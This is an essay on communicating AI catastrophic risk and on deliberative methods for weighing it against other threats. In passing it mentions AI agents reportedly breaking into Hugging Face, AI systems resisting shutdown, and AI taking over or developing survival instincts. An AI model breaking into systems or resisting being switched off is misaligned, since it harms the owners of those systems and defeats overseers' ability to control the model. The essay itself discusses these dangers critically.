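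In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments on how people weigh present harms against extinction. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

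The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. The only sign that they did came in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

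So a campaigner who mentions extinction probably won't make her audience care less about jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments in arguing that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments tested individuals and don't show how institutions respond. A regulator with ten staff can neglect present harms to work on extinction risk, even if no voter cares less about those harms.

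Longer texts seem to have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. The readers' views shifted substantially within one session, whereas rewording neutral articles to make AI sound more or less human made little or no difference. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% were at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. Readers may partly have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and neither study shows a lasting change.

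These findings don't contradict Seismic's. A message can persuade people and still seem less compelling than another message shown beside it.

### The case for saying it outright

Some groups therefore refuse to reframe the risk. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, headed by Nate Soares, whose Harvard lecture left its audience more worried. His 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a line that Trippenbach and colleagues think most people will dismiss in self-defense. Soares has argued that listeners respond well when a speaker treats the danger as an obvious thing to worry about, and badly when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

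He also has a practical reason to be blunt. His institute wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, and people who worry only about jobs have little reason to ask for one.

The British campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators on extinction risk directly. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is better evidence than a poll that politicians will publicly support action on the issue. But signing a statement takes little effort, and a legislator who agrees to a private briefing listens more patiently than a voter who sees an advertisement.

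### Do people act on messages about jobs?

The largest experiment on jobs messages had disappointing results for campaigners. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

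Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 percentage points, but it didn't make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one on Change.org, but only around 3% did. The survey company required the researchers to put the link at the end, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Seismic's respondents were also predicting their own behavior.

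Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views, though with the smaller sample they could have missed a slight one.

Making job losses sound closer doesn't seem to help much either. In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date weren't significantly more alarmed than those given 2060.

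The most recent tests suggest that campaigners may be able to raise both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The script that worked began with jobs, data centers and children, then covered catastrophic risks, and ended with specific rules.

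In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. This fits the idea that AI catastrophe had lacked a precedent.

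Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and the August script differed from July's in other ways too, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The opposing script also contained extravagant promises about health and food that participants didn't believe, so the case for regulation was tested against a weak argument.

### What climate campaigners learned

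Climate campaigners have tried reframing for much longer. Many hoped that people unmoved by global warming would support the same policies for the sake of clean air or new industries. In 2009, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet predicted that repeating such messages through trusted sources could produce the public engagement that policy needed (quoted in McCright et al., 2016).

*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea on nearly 1,700 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, community life or health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to change personal behavior and get involved as citizens. The other justifications did no better than climate risk. Reframing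 is supposed to win over people who don't think climate change is serious. Some of the larger estimated effects on that group were negative, though they could easily be due to chance.

The result conflicts with a 2012 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, who found that climate skeptics responded to messages about a kinder society or technological progress. Bernauer and McGrath copied some of that study's wording and still found almost no effect. They suggest that most people have heard so many arguments about climate change that one more text makes no difference. Since nobody has shown that the alternatives work better, they advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification rather than spend scarce money and attention on a new one.

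They acknowledge that people who know little about a subject may be easier to influence. Most people probably knew little about AI in 2024, which would explain why a single statement could move opinion by several points. Campaigners should expect smaller effects as people hear more about AI, especially from companies that can pay to respond. McCright and colleagues found that a message denying climate change lowered people's belief in it, while four hopeful framings did little or nothing to raise it.

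None of these experiments tested Nisbet's prediction, which was about years of repetition. But repeating an appeal to self-interest may do harm. Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* argues that people support public goods partly because they don't ask what they get out of them. In its view, inviting British people to compare what they put into the National Health Service with what they get back would damage that attitude. Similarly, someone who supports AI rules to save her own job may lose interest once she has a safe one.

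### Honesty, case by case

Suppose a father fears both that chatbots will encourage teenagers to harm themselves and that AI will eventually kill everyone. At a school meeting, he talks only about chatbots. He isn't deceiving anyone, because he means everything he says and the other parents don't expect a complete list of his worries.

An advocate is less clearly honest if she thinks job losses are a minor problem but stresses them because voters care about them. A doctor might tell a vain patient that quitting smoking will improve his skin. That is true, and he can easily guess that she is more worried about his lungs. But most voters couldn't guess that someone who talks about layoffs is more worried about extinction. The advocate may be telling the truth when she says some people will lose their jobs to AI, but she is lying if she says that is why she wants a law.

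She may also be tempted to exaggerate a problem she doesn't take very seriously. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose Research of testing a message that claimed far larger job losses than research supports, and calls this "optimizing disinformation". ITIF is a technology policy think tank that criticizes heavy regulation. Even so, message tests select for whatever persuades people, and false claims are often very persuasive.

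It is worse to imply that a policy serves a purpose it doesn't. Suppose the advocate fears that people will lose control of advanced AI, so she wants the government to license the chips used to train it, but her advertisements call this a plan to protect workers. Each sentence in the advertisements might be true on its own, but a worker who supports the plan will wrongly believe that it makes his job safer. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has argued that misleading people with true statements is generally no better than lying to them.

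An advocate can leave out her main reason without hiding it, since a thirty-second advertisement leaves out nearly everything. But if a reporter asks whether her campaign is really about extinction and she says no, she is lying. She is also hiding her reason if she tells her staff never to mention it, or sets up a parents' group so that nobody will connect the campaign with her.

### Would the strategy survive being announced?

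In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed what philosophers call the publicity test for actions that affect other people's rights. If a plan can succeed only in secret because people would resist it once they knew, it is unjust. An advocate can apply the test by imagining that she tells her audience exactly what she is doing.

| What the advocate does | What she would have to announce | Likely result |
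|---|---|---|
| Talks about child safety, which she also cares about | "I worry about extinction too" | Most support survives |
| Stresses jobs, which she considers a minor problem | "I bring up jobs because you care about them" | Some people feel manipulated |
| Presents chip licensing as protection for workers | "This won't save your job" | Support based on jobs disappears |
| Denies that extinction is her main reason | "What I told you was false" | People stop trusting her |

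Seismic has partly passed this test by publishing its strategy in a research paper. But the paper's readers are mostly other campaigners. The test matters for the workers who see the advertisement, and they almost certainly haven't read the paper.

Support can also fall for reasons unrelated to deception. Some voters might drop a good child safety bill because its sponsor believes in killer AI, which they find ridiculous. They would still have gotten the law they wanted, so they have less to complain about than the worker who wanted his job protected. The advocate should therefore ask why people would withdraw their support. If it's because the policy doesn't do what they thought, she has misled them.

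A plan can pass the test and still be wrong, as Kant recognized, because someone powerful enough can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway. The test is most useful for advocates, whose only power is persuasion.

### Allies who want different laws

The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because closed shops sent them customers. Their motives didn't matter much because both groups wanted the same law, whereas people who worry about AI taking jobs, people who worry about it harming children, and people who worry about losing control of it often want different laws.

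| Measure | Helps with jobs? | Helps protect children? | Helps prevent loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on replacing workers with AI | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Age limits on chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Safety tests before release | No | If they cover harm to minors | If they cover escaping control |
| Halt to more capable systems | Prevents some losses, causes others | Hardly | Yes, while it lasts |

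A halt would particularly strain the alliance. So much investment depends on AI that stopping might cause a recession, and people who had joined to protect jobs would then have good reason to oppose the halt.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect laws on everyday harms to "spill over" into protection against catastrophe. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and legal liability, and governments could later use the same institutions to look for greater dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without building anything useful.

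Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. From 1958, parents in and around St. Louis sent scientists their children's baby teeth, which contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. Fear for children helped build support for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Fallout declined, and children were safer. But public protest faded while the arms race continued. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

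An advocate can estimate whether reframing is worth this risk. Suppose a campaign about jobs and children has a 40% chance of producing a law, but only one in ten such laws would address loss of control. Her chance of getting a law that addresses it is then 4%. If a direct campaign had only a 10% chance of producing a law, but half of the laws it might produce addressed loss of control, her chance would be 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a more popular message can be the worse choice.

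If she were exposed, she could also lose the trust she needs. A lobbyist for an AI company could read Seismic's line about "mortal danger" to a committee considering a child safety bill, and ask what the bill is really for. That would also hurt the parents' groups behind the bill, even though they had hidden nothing. When reporters revealed who was paying for AI fellows in Congress, much of the argument was about the funder's motives instead of the fellows' work.

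### Shared measures, openly defended

People can honestly back the same measure for different reasons. An advocate of a law requiring AI safety testing could say that the tests would catch both chatbots that encourage self-harm and AI systems that resist being switched off, and that the second danger worries her more. A parent who cares only about the first danger can still support the law, knowing that it is also meant to address the second.

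Advocates may also lose less support than they fear by being candid. Engagious found that participants in the July groups supported all six proposed rules, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, an advocate gains little by hiding her reasons for wanting these rules.

The law's terms then matter more than the slogan. The preamble to the 1963 treaty listed ending the arms race and ending fallout as goals, but the binding terms dealt only with fallout. Advocates who want a testing law to cover loss of control should get that written in as a separate requirement. A legislature that wanted to protect only children would then have to delete the requirement openly, and voters would know that the law no longer covered loss of control.

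## Can the public be given a say without letting a poll ranking decide?

A government can give the public a say on AI risk without following a poll. It can brief a group of citizens, ask what they would put first, and commit to answering their recommendations. Researchers have developed careful methods for this and tried some on AI. But most of those exercises were about chatbots, hiring software or privacy, so it is still unclear how informed citizens would rank AI catastrophe against other threats.

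### Analysis and deliberation in turn

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, set out the classic plan for combining expert and public judgment. At the time, agencies often had scientists assess a risk and then summarize it for whoever had to decide. The committee thought this brought everyone else in too late, because scientists make value judgments long before they write the summary, such as when they choose which harms to count.

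The committee proposed an alternative that the National Academies call an analytic-deliberative process. In the analysis, experts use data and models to estimate how likely a harm is and how uncertain they are about it. In the deliberation, scientists, officials and the people affected discuss which outcomes matter, what the estimates mean and what is missing from them. Each stage raises questions to address in the other.

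A panel on AI might start by choosing the outcomes it wants experts to estimate, such as deaths over the next 30 years, the chance of extinction and lost jobs. The experts would have to report how much AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the chance of extinction in the 2022 tournament. The panel might ask what explains the gap before weighing AI against pandemics, and could ask the experts for more work if it couldn't reach a decision.

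Citizens contribute knowledge as well as values, since they often know things that specialists don't. A nurse may know that her colleagues click past an AI system's warnings, which a laboratory test would miss. Alternating the stages also helps people who discover what they want only when they learn what they would have to give up for it. Such people are a difficulty for Christiano's division of labor, in which citizens choose aims and experts choose means.

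The evidence that this process improves decisions was thin. The National Academies acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the committee's examples and that success had no clear definition. The process also takes time and money, so the committee advised matching it to the decision. An agency has little need for a citizens' panel to renew a testing contract, but it might well want one before proposing a halt to AI development.

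### Ranking the dangers at an imaginary school

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method specifically for ranking risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, objected that earlier rankings had described risks in inconsistent ways and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible. Their method works roughly like this:

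1. Experts decide what counts as a single risk, so that participants don't have to compare "disease" with "bus accidents in winter".
2. They choose the attributes people need to know about, such as expected deaths, the most people one event could kill, and how well scientists understand the danger.
3. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
4. Each participant ranks the risks alone, first by judging each one as a whole. The participant then says how much each attribute matters, and the researchers calculate the ranking those weights imply.
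5. Participants discuss the risks in groups and agree on a joint ranking, which the researchers compare with the individual ones.

The team tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked 22 health and safety risks at an invented middle school. Their rankings by overall judgment matched the calculated ones reasonably well, which suggests they had a fairly coherent idea of what makes a risk serious. Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings, though they didn't always agree on how much each attribute mattered.

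If one danger kills more pupils than another, could kill more of them at once and is harder to avoid, it ranks first however people weigh those measures. AI and pandemics may be harder to rank, because one may look worse by near-term deaths and the other by the chance of extinction. People who weigh those two measures differently would then disagree about the ranking even if they accepted the same estimates.

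Risk managers also compare dangers as part of their job, so other people might agree less. The school was imaginary, so there was no poll of its parents to show how much the information had changed anyone's ranking. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey. Researchers could use the same design for AI, giving one sample a bare list of threats and another the summary sheets and a day to discuss them.

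The sheet on AI catastrophe would be the hardest to write. An expert describing the risk of bus accidents can count past accidents, but an expert describing the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would have to give both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' estimate of 3%, and explain why they differ.

### What have citizens been asked about AI?

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the nonprofit The Collective Intelligence Project, contains the closest thing to a public ranking of AI's dangers. In June 2023, the organization asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in keeping AI safe for the public. Participants saw two statements at a time, voted for the one they preferred, and could add their own. The organizers sorted the final pool of 136 statements into 15 categories.

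Oversight, public understanding and governance came first, ahead of every specific danger. Statements about advanced AI, such as systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. The category that included lost jobs came ninth, although jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest in Seismic's message test. The word "safe" in the question probably helped advanced AI rank above jobs, since most people would call losing a job a misfortune rather than a safety problem.

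This was more a large vote than a deliberation. Only six participants went on to a discussion with OpenAI, which had agreed to consider and respond to the results. OpenAI accepted that overreliance on AI, one of the main concerns, needed more thorough evaluation, but most of its reply described work it was already doing.

In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, organizers poll a random sample, give people briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups, and poll them again. They also poll a control group that takes no part in the discussions. Suppose an AI system causes an accident between the two polls, and support for an AI rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group. The discussions then account for 10 points of the participants' rise, and the accident for the other 5.

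One such exercise was Meta's Community Forum, where people in several countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that some opinions changed substantially. People who didn't use chatbots were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, for instance, but the two groups generally moved toward each other.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's later polls were also about everyday uses of AI. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should build and use AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford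 CDDRL, a research center on democracy, lists Meta, Microsoft and four other companies as taking part in that project.

A citizens' assembly usually involves fewer people than a poll and ends with recommendations instead of poll results. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals. The organizers also surveyed 734 residents. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the serious concerns that emerged were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

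A volunteer group run by Project Save the World considered existential risk, meeting for five weeks and agreeing on its proposals by consensus. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) begins with the energy and water that data centers use, though the order may not reflect the group's priorities. The volunteers had realized that a group of interested people couldn't speak for the public, according to Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy*.

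All these exercises were only about AI, so they can't show how participants would have ranked it against nuclear war or a pandemic. Specialists shouldn't read the Swiss concerns as a rejection of their own, or the sixth place in The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise as an endorsement.

### How much risk would people accept?

Organizers could also ask people how much risk they would tolerate instead of asking them to rank threats. Someone who worries mostly about food prices can still have a firm view on how high a chance of disaster AI companies should be allowed to create, and a regulator could use that answer directly.

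Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a 2025 survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year.

That would be an extremely strict limit on catastrophe. To keep expected deaths to 150 a year in a world of eight billion people, the chance of extinction would have to stay below about 1 in 53 million a year, or roughly 1 in 700,000 over 75 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 2,700 times that 75-year limit. But most respondents surely weren't doing this arithmetic, and by "as safe as flying" they may just have meant "very safe".

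The questions that mentioned a downside are more informative. Eighty percent of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves 360 million lives on average, or 36 million for each year of delay. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so AI would have to prevent more than half of those deaths for the delay to cause more deaths than it prevented.

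A majority also supported a delay of 50 years. If the reduction in risk was the same, that would save only about 7 million lives for each year of delay, so if AI could prevent one death in eight, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. Those respondents may have cared about more than the number of lives, or they may not have thought much about how long 50 years is.

Half of the sample wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half apparently either might accept it or weren't sure, although nearly all respondents had wanted aviation-level safety. If people accept more risk from AI when the benefit is larger, as Starr assumed they do with other hazards, a single limit can't represent what the public accepts.

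A regulator would also need a way to tell whether companies were within the limit. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts about such limits in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set limits alone, but disagreed on whether to justify a limit by people's preferences, expert opinion, other industries' standards or something else. They also thought that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking, and that companies might underestimate a risk to stay below the threshold. If the public accepted at most a 1% risk of extinction, AI development could go ahead under the superforecasters' estimate but would have to stop under the AI experts'.

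### Who writes the briefing?

An organizer who controls what people read before they deliberate can influence what they decide. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed became more worried after hearing only Soares's side, and a panel that heard only from AI companies might move just as far in the other direction.

The choice of questions matters too, as the National Academies stressed in describing how many judgments go into formulating a problem. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of its 136 statements itself. It also removed submissions that it couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". For specialists who want a halt to AI development, this was one of the most important answers.

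Organizers can reduce slant in a panel's briefing by having people who disagree write it together. For AI catastrophe, they could ask a specialist, a skeptical superforecaster and a critic who cares more about present harms to write a section each and comment on the other two. They could also give two panels differently worded briefings. If both panels reached much the same ranking, that would suggest the wording matters less than critics fear.

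Participants also resist organizers' ideas to some extent. In the 2023 exercise, they wrote fewer than a third of the statements but all five of the most popular ones. Pollsters choose the questions as well, usually without letting respondents add their own.

### Can forty people speak for everyone?

Even a perfectly random panel of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 202 people and 3 for 1,000. If the panel of 40 voted 24 to 16 for a halt to AI development, the public could still be evenly divided. Real panels are less random, because many people turn down an invitation to spend several days discussing policy.

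A bigger panel would be more accurate, but it would have no more right to make law, because other citizens didn't choose its members and can't remove them. A panel's advice can still influence the law if an elected legislature asks for it and makes the final decision. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended removing the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

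Ireland may hold a citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from one of the governing parties. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar call that came out of a day-long meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh that spring.

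The Irish record also supports a different objection, that voters don't share the opinions people reach after days of discussion. In March 2024, large majorities rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care. The amendments came from another assembly's proposals, though the government had changed the wording. A politician who uses a panel's ranking of AI to predict the next election could be badly wrong.

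Fishkin thinks ordinary opinion is often poorly informed because one voter among millions has little reason to study a policy. He told Democracy Community that deliberation overcomes this "rational ignorance" by giving each person one voice in a group of ten. The panel's answer then shows what people would think if they had a good reason to study the question, so it is better evidence of their considered values than a poll, even where it predicts votes less accurately.

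Deliberation might also affect how participants vote later. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes a large exercise whose organizers tested this by following up a year later, at the American midterm elections. But a few hundred better-informed voters can't protect a policy from millions of others, so a government that follows a panel's advice on AI still has to persuade people who weren't on the panel.

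### When the answer is unwelcome

Specialists, funders and governments that disagreed with the result would all owe the participants something, but how much would depend on the procedure and on how much power each of them had.

| Procedure | A specialist who disagrees | A funder who disagrees | A government that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating analysis and deliberation | Says which estimate or value judgment she disputes | Can pay for the missing analysis | Explains where it departs from the panel's reasoning |
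| Informed risk ranking | Shows whether she would change the summary sheets or the weights | Can fund a low-ranked risk, but can't claim informed public support | Publishes the weights it used instead |
| Citizens' assembly | Campaigns against the recommendation openly | Can keep its cause, and explains any spending on politics | Answers each recommendation by a set date |
| Survey of acceptable risk | Gives evidence that the risk is above or below the limit | Can pay for better ways to measure the risk | Says what benefit justifies exceeding the limit |

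Suppose an informed panel ranks AI catastrophe fifth out of six threats. If its members relied on a lower forecast than the specialist's, she can ask them to re-examine the evidence. If they accepted her forecast and still ranked AI fifth, she can keep working on AI, but she can no longer tell a minister that people would agree with her if they understood the danger.

A foundation has more freedom, since a panel on national priorities doesn't decide how private donors spend their money. The foundation would owe participants more if it had invited them to help divide its own budget, as in participatory grantmaking.

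The government has the greatest duty to answer a public panel, which may well want more caution than ministers do. If a representative panel, after hearing the downsides of delay, still supported a ten-year delay as strongly as Noetel's respondents did, a minister who preferred faster development would have to explain why the benefits justified the extra risk. She should promise that explanation before the panel meets, because afterwards she could easily decide that an awkward result didn't need one. OpenAI promised only to consider the 2023 ranking and respond, so once it replied, participants couldn't hold it to anything more.
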